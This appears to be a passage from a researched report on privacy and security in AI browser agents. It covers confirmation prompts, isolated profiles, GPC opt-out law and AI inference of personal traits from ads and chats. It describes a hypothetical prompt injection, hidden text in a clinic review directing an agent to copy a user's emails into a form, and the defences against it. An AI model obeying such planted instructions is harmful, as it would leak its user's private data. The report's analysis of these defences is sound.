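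A confirmation request protects people only if they read it and can tell from it what is about to happen. When Atlas launched, the software developer Simon Willison complained that its main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas also had a "Watch Mode" to keep users attentive while the agent was on sensitive sites. Constant attention is a lot to ask of people who use an agent largely so that they can do something else in the meantime.

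Brave has decided against asking permission for each site. Its developers say their experience with browsers shows that frequent warnings with little useful information teach people to ignore warnings altogether. They reserve requests for actions that the alignment checker flags as risky. This is the judgement of people who build browsers, and they give no figures for how often users stop reading. It is easy to see how it could happen, though. Suppose an agent asks ten questions a day and an attacker is behind one in every 5,000. On average, the user would approve harmless requests for 500 days before meeting the one that mattered. (These numbers are invented, but real attacks would have to be very common for the problem to go away.)

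Companies' product changes are indirect evidence that people dislike constant questions. Anthropic now offers three modes for its extension. Claude can ask before each action, check its own actions and ask only when needed, or skip approvals. In the newer side panel, the middle option is the default, although Claude returns to asking about each step if the safety check keeps blocking it. OpenAI's cloud browser still asks about every new site by default, but users can let ChatGPT check the addresses itself, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. These options may reflect that people stop reading the requests, or merely that they want the agent to finish sooner, and we can't tell which from the settings alone.

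Brave has this problem too. Its help page has an entry for an agent that "asks for permission repeatedly", and Brave tells users to expect this for sensitive actions.

Fewer confirmation requests might make people read each one more carefully, but they also make the user's safety depend more on whichever model triggers them. If that model fails to detect an attack, the browser won't ask the user about it.

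### Running the agent without the user's logins

Brave runs its agent in a separate browser profile with its own cookies and logins, so an agent that has been tricked can't open the user's email or other existing accounts, even if every other defence fails. In May, Brave made the feature available in all versions of its browser, but only to people who turn on an experimental setting.

Atlas had a logged-out mode with much the same purpose, and OpenAI has kept the idea in its desktop app's built-in browser and its cloud browser. If a task in the cloud browser needs an account, another model first checks the password request for phishing. The user then enters the password in a form that the model doing the task can't see.

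The protection weakens as the user signs in to more accounts. Brave's agent profile remains after its window closes, and OpenAI's cloud browser stays signed in to each account until the session expires or the user clears it. If someone opens their webmail in the cloud browser in March to find a receipt and then forgets about it, the agent may still have access to the mailbox when it visits a hostile page in April.

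A cloud browser also leaves its pages and sessions with the operator. The security company Trail of Bits warns in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that data sent to an operator's servers "leaves the user's control entirely".

Keeping the agent logged out reduces its usefulness more than any other safeguard. Without logins, it can compare clinics' prices, but it can't move an existing appointment or look up the date in an email. OpenAI's security chief recommended logged-out mode for tasks that don't need an account, and thought logged-in mode was most appropriate for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison, who quoted this advice, worried that a collection of partial defences would give people a false sense of security.

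Companies have since given agents more access. OpenAI's extension can work on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail and LinkedIn, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026). In July, Google let its Gemini Spark agent use accounts already open in Chrome and, with permission, saved passwords, according to Sood's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026). The safest way to run an agent is still available, but these companies aren't promoting it.

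### Blocking a site, or turning the AI off

Users can also keep an assistant away from particular pages. OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* explained that users could click the lock icon in the address bar to stop ChatGPT from reading the current site. Perplexity's Comet had no equivalent at the time, so a careful user had to open the assistant from a tab with nothing sensitive in it. OpenAI's Chrome extension has a list of blocked sites, which would suit a bank or a patient portal. The list is less useful for a clinic that someone has just found through a search, since they would have to think of blocking the site before asking the assistant for help with it.

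Mozilla offers a broader switch in Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026. Its "Block AI enhancements" setting covers current and future generative AI features in the browser. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* says that the choice survives updates, so users shouldn't have to find a new setting whenever Mozilla adds a feature. The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026) reports that Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, promised that AI would be "something people can easily turn off".

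This is a simple and strong safeguard for what it covers, because a feature that never runs can't send a page anywhere or follow instructions hidden in it. It doesn't cover ChatGPT's own website, where people can still type whatever they like. The features it blocks range from a sidebar for outside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to translation and the image descriptions that help blind people read PDFs. Mozilla also lets users turn features on or off individually, so they can keep the useful ones, but choosing requires some idea of what each one does with data.

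Chrome users can turn off auto browse and keep the rest of Gemini. Brave's agent is off by default, which protects people who never open the settings.

### What the safeguards do for the clinic booking

In the fertility clinic example, a patient review contained hidden instructions to copy the woman's emails into a comment form. Chrome's filter might recognise the review as hostile and stop the attack there. If it doesn't, and the agent tries to open her webmail, the relevance check should block this, since booking the appointment doesn't require her mailbox. The critic could also block the move. This supports the browser makers' argument, because the attack has to get past several checks, some of which never process the review.

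Suppose she had instead asked the agent to find the referral letter in her email and book the appointment. Her mailbox would be relevant to the task, and the agent would have a legitimate reason to put some of its contents into a form on the clinic's site. Much more would then depend on the filter, the critic and the final confirmation. If Chrome asks whether to "submit the form" without showing what is in it, she will probably agree, because submitting a form is what she asked for.

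The safeguards also affect more than attacks. The table shows how each one bears on the three routes by which her data could leave.

| Safeguard | Advertisers and trackers | The operator | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the agent to relevant sites | Fewer unnecessary visits for trackers to log | Less page text sent, if Chrome enforces the reading limit | Harder to reach her mailbox |
| Second model that checks actions | Little effect | No reduction | May block an action she didn't request |
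| Filter for hostile text | No effect | No reduction | May catch the review |
| Confirmation requests | She can stop her details going to another clinic | Page text has usually gone already | She can refuse, if the request shows enough |
| Separate profile or no logins | Harder to link the visit to her usual cookies | No pages from her existing accounts | No open mailbox to steal from |
| Blocking the assistant on a site | No effect | That site's text stays out | Can't use that site to reach the assistant |
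| Turning the browser's AI off | No effect on ordinary trackers | Nothing sent by those features | No built-in assistant to manipulate |

Most of these designs protect against attackers. Only some reduce the data Google receives, and the designs do little about trackers, for which browsers have separate tools. None stops the clinic from uploading her email address to an ad platform after she books.

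For now, the limits on her booking would also depend largely on which company's agent she chooses. Google designed its site lists and critic for Chrome's own Gemini agent. If she instead installs OpenAI's extension, which works in Chrome, Edge, Brave and Opera, she relies on the narrower limits that OpenAI sets for itself. A browser could in principle impose one set of limits on every agent that runs in it.

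## The case that the browser is the wrong place to rely on

Some critics would not want people to rely on the browser even if it set the same limits for every agent. Privacy advocates and some security researchers argue that operators already hold what people tell an assistant, that some browser makers also sell ads or assistants, that settings leave the work to users, and that the newest personal agents don't run in the user's browser at all.

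### What the operator already holds

When someone asks a chatbot what egg freezing costs, the browser encrypts the question and delivers it to the operator. After that, no browser setting can make the operator delete the question or stop it from using the question to choose an ad next month.

Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* raised this concern in November 2024, about 15 months before ChatGPT's first ads. The campaign group warned that companies might reuse chat logs, which can include highly personal details such as questions about health, to target ads or train models. OpenAI said at the time that it had no current interest in putting ads in ChatGPT, but Privacy International advised readers to take that "with a pinch of salt" because Facebook and Instagram had also begun without ads. The group was right to doubt OpenAI's statement, and people who had confided in ChatGPT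 before the ads arrived had to look for a remedy in OpenAI's settings rather than their browser's.

People already trust companies with their email and bank records on much the same terms, though, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2023 it took action against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had promised to keep health data private and then gave users' email addresses to Facebook and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million, and the FTC barred it from sharing health data for ads. So the law can govern what a company does with data on its servers, but in this case the FTC acted years after the sharing began. The law also offers less help when a company openly changes its promise, as OpenAI has done several times with its ad rules.

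### Browser makers with something to sell

Google makes Chrome, sells ads and runs Gemini. If Chrome blocks more trackers, Google's ad business may earn less, and if Chrome shows Gemini fewer pages, Gemini becomes less useful. Microsoft has a similar mix of interests in its Edge browser. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, was unusually open about the attraction. In a podcast in April 2025, Srinivas said that one reason to build a browser was to collect data from outside Perplexity's own app and understand users better, and linked this to more personal ads. (The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Perplexity was phasing out ads.)

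Google's record gives critics some support. It dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, and it is now adding a switch for Global Privacy Control (GPC), the main opt-out signal. *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the switch will probably appear only where local law requires it. Google could presumably offer it everywhere with little extra effort. But sites elsewhere can often legally ignore the signal, and a switch that does nothing might mislead people.

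Apple depends far less on ads, but it hasn't made the signal prominent either. In *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, Heer (2026) found the setting under "Advanced" in a test version of Safari, although Apple puts its own anti-tracking features under "Privacy". So an awkwardly placed setting is weak evidence that a company is protecting its ad sales.

Evidence about Google's ad systems is harder to reconcile. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) cites Google's documentation, which says that when Google receives the GPC signal in certain states, it serves only non-personalised ads and turns off customer-list targeting. It also cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites, which found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Part of the gap may arise because Google and the auditors define honouring the signal differently, since an outside audit can usually record what a page sends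 to Google but not what Google then does with it. This limit on outside checks is also a reason not to take Google's documentation on trust.

The conflict of interest matters much less for attacks. Google gains nothing when a hostile page steals someone's email, and the publicity would hurt it. Users can also choose another browser. Mozilla, Brave and DuckDuckGo helped create GPC, but they have commercial ties too. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google for making Google the default search engine, and Brave sells its own ads.

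If Chrome sets limits for every agent, it will also be restricting OpenAI's extension, which competes with Google's Gemini. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Google chose those limits to protect users or Gemini.

### The work of managing settings

A careful ChatGPT user who browses with Chrome has a lot of settings to find. OpenAI has separate controls for personalised ads, memory and marketing cookies. Google has others for saved Gemini activity and for auto browse. The user may also want to choose sites that each assistant isn't allowed to read, and will have to start again with the next assistant.

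The privacy law that California's voters approved in 2020 says that "most consumers never have the time to read or understand" companies' privacy policies. Zhao and Shaikh (2026) cited that passage in *Notices & Disclosures*, a presentation to the board of CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. Their colleagues Anderson and McCulloh (2026), in *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, reviewed more than 40 public comments and found that confusion about privacy rights was a common theme. Neither source measures how many people are confused, and the comments came largely from businesses and campaigners with a stake in the rules.

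Supporters of browser settings can answer that a good setting removes most of this work. Mahoney (2026), in *California's Opt Me Out Act*, contrasts turning on one browser option with opting out separately at hundreds of websites. Amazon says it received about 349.5 million requests in 2025 to opt out of advertising based on activity across different companies' services. According to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), a filing with the web's main standards body, most came from visits with GPC already on. That is almost a million requests a day, far more than people would make by filling in forms. The total doesn't measure how many people use the signal, because one person can visit Amazon hundreds of times a year.

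Much then depends on the default. Brave and DuckDuckGo send GPC unless the user turns it off, while Safari users have to find the checkbox first. Even a perfect default would apply only to the choices GPC covers, and GPC has no option for refusing the use of chats for ads.

### Agents that work somewhere else

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, and it reached the top of Apple's free app chart (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked*, 2026). On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI's Chrome extension has fewer users.

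Meta's Muse can phone an insurer to haggle over a price or cancel a forgotten streaming subscription while its user does something else, according to *OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI runs each of its rival agents, called Dots, on a separate cloud computer with its own browser, and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to Europe. Dots can browse, send email and buy things on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

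To connect an email account to an agent, the user typically signs in once and approves the access. The email company then gives the agent's operator a digital key, which the operator's servers use to fetch messages directly. The user's browser may be used for the sign-in, but it isn't involved afterwards.

Suppose the woman in the fertility clinic example messages a Dot from her phone and asks it to find her referral letter and book an appointment. The Dot could read the letter through her connected mailbox and open the clinic's site in its own cloud browser. Chrome's site lists, its critic and any tracker blocker on her laptop would have no effect, because the browsing would happen in the cloud, even if her laptop were switched off. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, warned in March 2025 that agents like this would need access to people's browsers, calendars,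 payment details and messages, and would almost certainly process that data on remote servers. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) describes similar access to emails, logins, calendar events and, with some agents, phone notifications.

The browser makers' ideas could still be useful here. OpenAI can build site limits and confirmation requests into a Dot's cloud browser, and Dots already ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge. An email company can offer a read-only key that the user can cancel later. The clinic's trackers might even collect less information, since the visit would come from a cloud computer instead of the woman's own browser with its usual cookies.

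But these protections come from the agent's operator and the email company, so this reply largely supports the critics' point. Meta also stresses that each Muse agent runs on its own secure computer. That may keep one user's data from another user's agent, but it doesn't keep the data from Meta.

### What the critics would do instead

Many critics prefer rules about what companies may do with data, whichever device or browser it came from. One such rule would limit reuse for a new purpose, so an operator could answer a question about egg freezing but would have to ask the user again before using the question to choose ads. California already has a general rule of this kind, which ties the use of data to what people would reasonably expect. Zhao and Shaikh recommended adding examples to it and telling companies that phrases such as "as long as necessary" are too vague to describe how long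 they keep data. The FTC warned in February 2024 that a company might break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow new uses of people's data.

Purpose limits need careful wording because an assistant's memory, like ad targeting, reuses old conversations. Someone who has told a chatbot about a nut allergy probably wants it to remember that when suggesting recipes, but may not want the allergy to affect their ads. A rule would have to distinguish between these uses.

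Another option is to keep personalised ads off until the user agrees to them. In a July 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court ruled that a company would find it very hard to justify personalised ads without consent. Requiring consent can cover a company's use of its own users' data, but people may agree without reading the request, especially if refusing makes the service worse.

Bans would require less of users. The EU's Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms from using sensitive data, such as health data, to profile people for ad targeting, and from showing children ads based on profiling. It is less clear when a chatbot counts as an online platform. A ban on using sensitive chats for ads also requires the operator to identify those chats, as OpenAI does to keep ads away from health conversations. A ban on using any past chat for ads would avoid this problem, though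 it would cost the companies more.

Some critics would keep the products off the market, or at least off their own computers, for now. The research firm Gartner advised organisations in December 2025 to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. If developers can't fully prevent prompt injection, people who give an agent access to their mailbox are in effect helping to test it. Waiting also has drawbacks, particularly for people who find it difficult to type or click. A company can also limit its first release, as Anthropic did in August 2025 when it gave its Chrome extension to 1,000 users.

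Regulators have looked at chat data directly. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they make money from companion chatbots and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The orders did not restrict ads. The next month, dozens of advocacy groups asked the FTC to block Meta's plan to use AI chats to choose ads.

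### How a browser setting gets legal force

An earlier signal, Do Not Track, shows why the law matters. Every major browser offered it, but as Rijo explains, no law required websites to obey it, and they ignored it. In 2018, California created a right to refuse the sale of personal data, and the designers of GPC then built a signal to exercise that right.

With GPC, the browser adds a field called "Sec-GPC", with the value 1, to each request it sends to a website. The signal has no value that means consent, so sending nothing does not count as consent.

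A business that sells or shares personal data in California must treat the signal as a valid request to stop. "Share" here means only giving data to another company so that it can target ads using someone's activity across different businesses. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a draft revision of the rules, a shop that recognises a logged-in customer must apply the request to the customer's account and to any offline sale or sharing, not just to the browser.

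If a pharmacy uploads a list of its customers' email addresses to an ad platform, California's rules generally treat that as sharing. A customer whose browser sent a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal while they were logged in to the pharmacy's site should therefore not be on the list. The browser doesn't detect the upload, but its signal can still keep the customer's address out of it if the pharmacy obeys the law.

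Some companies ignore the opt-out signals that browsers send. The vehicle maker Polaris agreed to pay $910,986 in a case partly about ignored browser signals. Investigators also saw its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker, according to *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026). FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. US Senator Ron Wyden urged state regulators to act together against companies that selectively ignore opt-outs, according to Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion*.

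Sources give different counts of the states that require websites to honour such signals. The W3C filing says at least five require GPC, while Rijo found lists with eight, eleven and twelve. The filing also says more than 385,000 websites declare support for GPC, but Rijo points out that declaring support doesn't prove a site obeys the signal.

### California's browser law and the EU proposal

California requires websites to obey the signal but has not required browsers to offer it, as the law firm BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act* explains. From 1 January 2027, the law will forbid a business to develop or maintain a browser without an opt-out setting that a reasonable person can easily find and use (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1798.136*). It doesn't require the browser to turn the setting on, and it protects browser makers from liability when a website ignores the signal. In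 *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), The Markup expected people across the country to benefit, but they will benefit less if Chrome shows the setting only in some states.

On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) formally proposed more detailed rules. These would name GPC as a recognised signal and require businesses to honour it before they start any tracking used for sale or sharing. Otherwise, a tracker could report the visit before the business applies the opt-out. The public can comment until 20 January 2027, so the browser law will take effect before these rules are final.

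The European Commission proposed a broader signal in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to accept automated signals that people use to give consent, refuse it or object to direct marketing. News publishers and other media services would be exempt. Browser makers, except small and medium-sized ones, would have to let people set these signals. Websites would have two years to comply after the law took effect, and browser makers four. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before any of this becomes law, and they can change or remove these rules.

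### Whether the rules reach chats

GPC mostly doesn't cover the chat data a company collects itself. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) describes a request not to sell or share data with anyone "other than the one the person intends to interact with". Someone who types a question into ChatGPT intends to interact with OpenAI. Under California's draft rules, a business that doesn't sell or share data also need not apply the opt-out.

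The EU proposal could go further, because European law gives people a right to object when a company uses their data for direct marketing, even if the company collected the data itself. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to different uses.

| Use of data | California's opt-out signal | EU signal, as the Commission proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's tracker reports a visit to an ad company | Covered | Covered |
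| A pharmacy uploads a customer's email address to an ad platform | Covered, if it can connect the signal to the customer | Probably covered, on the same condition |
| OpenAI sends a user's cookie ID to an ad platform to promote ChatGPT | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| OpenAI uses past chats to choose an ad in ChatGPT | Not covered | Probably covered |
| OpenAI uses only the current chat to choose an ad | Not covered | Unclear |
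| A personal agent reads connected email to do a task | Not covered | Not covered |

Californians have a separate right to limit how businesses use sensitive information, including health data, and this right can cover a company's own use. But the browser law defines its signal only as an opt-out from sale and sharing, so a ChatGPT user would have to ask OpenAI directly to limit its use of sensitive information.

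California's law may not cover the browsers that personal agents use. It defines a browser as an interactive application that "consumers" use to find and visit websites. A Dot's cloud browser visits them for the consumer, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't require it to offer the signal there. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 566 (Lowenthal)* (2025) analysed, also applied to browser engines, the underlying software that loads and displays pages. That wording might have covered an agent's browser more clearly.

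## How much AI can infer from ordinary browsing and advertising

A browser's opt-out signal can stop a pharmacy from passing a customer's email address to an ad platform, but it can't prevent others from guessing that customer's age, income or politics from other material. Researchers call it attribute inference when a model works out a private fact from clues in text or images that don't state it. Advertisers have used older software to draw such conclusions for years, so the question is how much generative AI adds.

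*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at a junction on their commute "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

Researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled by hand whichever of eight attributes, including sex and income, they could infer about each author. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time, with agreement ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as a human reader and worked 240 times faster.

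The 85.5% figure counts only labels of which the researchers were at least "quite certain", and the labels were their own judgements, which the Reddit users never confirmed. That left 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 that eight attributes for 520 people would give. GPT-4 could therefore usually infer what a careful reader could, but it couldn't necessarily work out 85% of the facts about any Reddit user.

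### From a feed of ads to a profile

People have less control over the ads they see than over whether they post on Reddit. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested whether those ads alone reveal private facts, and presented the results at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026. Their data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser plugin that copied the ads in their Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers also answered a questionnaire about themselves, so the researchers could check each guess. After filtering, the data covered 435,314 ad views from 891 people.

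The method had three stages. First, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model described each ad with a caption, labels for its tone, an industry category and the names of any brands or places. Next, the researchers grouped the ads into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than 389 seconds. Sessions averaged about seven ads. For each session, the model guessed the person's gender, age, income, education, employment and party preference, and wrote a short explanation. Finally, it read all of a person's explanations in order and made its final guesses. The model had no access to the person's posts or browsing history and had not been trained for the task.

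Suppose the woman from the fertility clinic example scrolls past four ads in one session: a loan for first-time home buyers, a part-time business degree, prenatal vitamins and women's running shoes. A model would probably guess that she is a woman in her late twenties or thirties with a degree and a full-time job. The vitamins and shoes suggest her gender, the business degree suggests her education and work, and the loan fits the age range. The ads reveal little about how she votes, but the method requires a guess, so the model would have to rely on how people like her tend to vote. If her next few sessions were full of ads for retirement cruises, the last stage could raise the estimate of her age.

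Any of these guesses could be wrong. The vitamin company may have aimed its ad at every woman her age, and she may have looked up home loans for her brother. The study did not ask the model to guess anything about health or pregnancy.

### How good the guesses were

The table shows the accuracy of guesses based on each person's full history. The researchers compared these guesses with two baselines that ignore the ads and use national census and election-survey figures. One always guesses the most common group in the population, and the other picks a group at random in proportion to its size. The last column is an additional check, calculated from the study's demographic figures, and shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common group among the volunteers.

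| Attribute (number of choices) | Gemini, from the ads | Commonest group nationally | Random pick from national figures | Commonest group among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 75% | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| Age (7) | 41% | 21% | 15% | 21% |
| Party preference (5) | 40% | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Education (3) | 45% | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| Employment (3) | 62% | 57% | 47% | 57% |
| Income (12) | 9% | 9% | 8% | 16% |

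The last column matters because the volunteers weren't typical Australians. Nearly two-thirds were men and more than three-quarters had a degree. The national baseline scored only 3% on party because it always guessed the conservative Coalition, which just 28 of the 891 volunteers preferred. Always guessing "Labor" without looking at the ads would have scored 37%, almost as much as the model scored using them.

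Gemini could infer a good deal about gender and age from the ads, but much less about education, employment and party. On income, it did no better than the national baselines. Its wrong guesses were often close, and its age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. The ads also carried some political signal. For party, Gemini scored 24% on macro F1, which weights small and large groups equally, while always answering "Labor" would score about 11%.

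A stranger who obtained someone's ads wouldn't know the mix of volunteers in advance, so the national baselines are a reasonable test of what that stranger would gain from seeing the ads. The baselines are less useful for judging how much the ads reveal about one person's politics.

Chen and colleagues also asked six people to guess from 100 single sessions. The people looked at the ad images, while the models received the written descriptions.

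| Attribute | Six people, average | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73.7% | 60% | 76% | 75% |
| Age | 21.8% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Party preference | 25.0% | 32% | 25% | 31% |
| Education | 33.7% | 47% | 46% | 51% |
| Employment | 37.8% | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| Income | 8.5% | 6% | 11% | 8% |

With only 100 sessions, a gap of a few points means little. The models clearly beat people on education and employment, and the two stronger models matched people on gender. The stronger models showed no clear improvement on political party, which suggests that a better model won't help much if the ads contain few clues.

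In the same comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash processed 100 sessions in 138 seconds for about 18 cents. The people needed two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour, so the model was 52 times faster and 223 times cheaper. At that price, processing all 63,864 sessions would cost about $114, or 13 cents per volunteer. However, these figures leave out the last stage, and people easily beat this model at inferring gender.

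### Why removing sensitive ad options leaves the clues

In 2022, Meta removed options that let advertisers target people by subjects such as political beliefs, health causes, sexual orientation and religious practices. But Meta's software still selects who sees each ad, and it favours people who are likely to respond. If a climate charity asks Facebook to show its petition to all Australian adults, and left-leaning people click on it more often, the software will learn to show it to more people like them. Being shown the petition then becomes a clue to someone's politics, even though the charity never asked for left-leaning people and Meta may not have labelled anyone.

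In Chen and colleagues' data, for instance, poorer and otherwise vulnerable people saw more gambling ads. An earlier version of their paper also cited research showing that advertisers can get around targeting rules by choosing innocent-looking interests that stand in for a protected group. To remove the signal completely, a platform would have to stop learning from who responds to which ad, and that learning is a large part of what it sells.

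The researchers think browser extensions are the most likely way for someone to collect the ads. An ad blocker, coupon finder or translator needs permission to read pages, so it could also copy the ads it finds there and send them to a commercial model. Facebook would have no record of the resulting profile. The team didn't build a malicious extension, but the volunteers' plugin collected ads from the same position in the browser.

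An extension that can read a Facebook page can also read the person's name and posts, so its developer may not need the ads. The researchers argue that a developer might still prefer to collect ads because extension stores are more likely to notice an extension that collects browsing histories or entire pages. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A browser can help by letting extensions read fewer pages, which would protect the ads and everything else on the pages they can't read.

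### Chats, searches and requests from agents

People's conversations with chatbots reveal more about them than the ads they see. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the full ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated for research. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, guess such facts from the rest. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Some clues were obvious, such as Brazilians writing in Portuguese.

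For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories, so they could test whether chats reveal more than the records search companies already hold. The table compares the F1 score from chats with the highest of the scores from Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 (Google searches) |
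| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 (YouTube searches) |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 (Google searches) |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 (YouTube searches) |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 (Google searches) |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 (Google searches) |

Chats were the best source for three attributes and searches for the other three, mostly by small margins. At least for these attributes, people have about as much reason to worry about their search history as about their ChatGPT history.

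The mistakes in the larger group followed stereotypes. The model correctly identified only half of the women as female, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and got the age bracket wrong for all 59 people aged 45 or over. If an advertiser relied on these guesses, a 50-year-old female engineer might never see an ad for a job that would suit her.

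*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that a model could correctly infer 15 of 21 attributes from a single chat, though this was the most extreme case, not a typical one. Models have had less success with personality. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared models' guesses from 555 interviews with questionnaires filled in by the same people, and concluded that the models were still limited at this. Tailoring ads to personality would require better guesses.

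Agents can also reveal information about their users through the requests they send to outside services such as maps and booking systems. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 fictional users and had an agent do four tasks for each. They asked models to guess 17 facts about each user from the agent's requests and the services' replies. The models were right 26% of the time, against 18% when they guessed with no evidence. Linking a user's four tasks raised accuracy to 33%, so a company that handles all of someone's requests can learn more than a single map service can. The models almost never worked out exact identifiers, getting 35 right in 16,000 attempts. Real people's requests may contain more or fewer clues, because in this study another model wrote the tasks after seeing each user's full profile.

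### What older methods could already do

*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, noted that Staab and colleagues had compared GPT-4 with human readers. It argued that the risk is therefore "not unique to LLMs" and that the models only speed it up. Older studies of ads support this objection.

*Betrayed by Your Ads!* (Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran, 2012) used the web histories of 40 volunteers to test whether ads revealed the interest profiles Google had built from that browsing. About 79% of the inferred interests were correct, and the method recovered up to 58% of a profile. *The Price of Free* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2016) collected the ads that 217 people saw in Android apps and used them to train ordinary classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups. The classifiers identified gender with 75% accuracy and whether someone had children with 66%.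 The ads also reflected users' income, although Google offered advertisers no way to target it.

Ten years later, Chen and colleagues' model also got 75% on gender. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the people and the ads were different and Meng and colleagues also used a list of some of the apps on each phone. But they provide no evidence that language models have made ads much more revealing about gender. Older methods can still be powerful. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026), a trained neural network matched short browsing sessions to the right person in a known group 89.8% of the time.

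The biggest change is that these inferences now take less work. Meng and colleagues had to survey more than 200 people and train a classifier for each fact they wanted to predict. Someone with a language model can skip both steps and ask a new question in plain English, such as whether a person seems to be looking for a job. This adds little for Google and Meta, which have long had the data and engineers to train classifiers, but much more for a small data broker or someone who sells a coupon extension.

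Language models are also more accurate than older methods on ordinary text. Zaman and Garimella trained a conventional classifier on the same ChatGPT histories, and it scored 0.52 for country and 0.64 for gender, well below the language model, though the two were almost level on age. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the gender of Twitter users with 90.2% accuracy, while the best entry in a 2018 competition had managed 82.2% on a different set of tweets. The objection is therefore fairly strong for ads but weaker for text that people write.

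### Hiding the clues

Deleting names and places from a text gives only limited protection. When Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from 86% to 55%. The anonymised comments still contained clues such as local slang and habits. They also found that models rarely refused to make such guesses. Refusal rates ranged from zero to 10.7%, depending on the company. Stricter refusals would stop only some people, since anyone can download an open model and run it without the company's filters.

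Newer defences use one model to check another. In the method that *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) builds on, one model rewrites a text, a second tries to infer facts about the author, and the first then removes the clues behind those guesses. The paper develops a version that runs locally, so people don't have to send their private text to another company. *Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) combines rewriting with added wording meant to make a model refuse to guess. An attacker who spotted the added wording could presumably delete it.

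Rewriting a question can also remove details the chatbot needs. A woman asking about egg freezing needs to give her age to get a useful answer, but not her employer. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) presents a method meant to remove only the clues that don't matter to the request. People may also want a chatbot to draw some conclusions about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalisation and a privacy risk.

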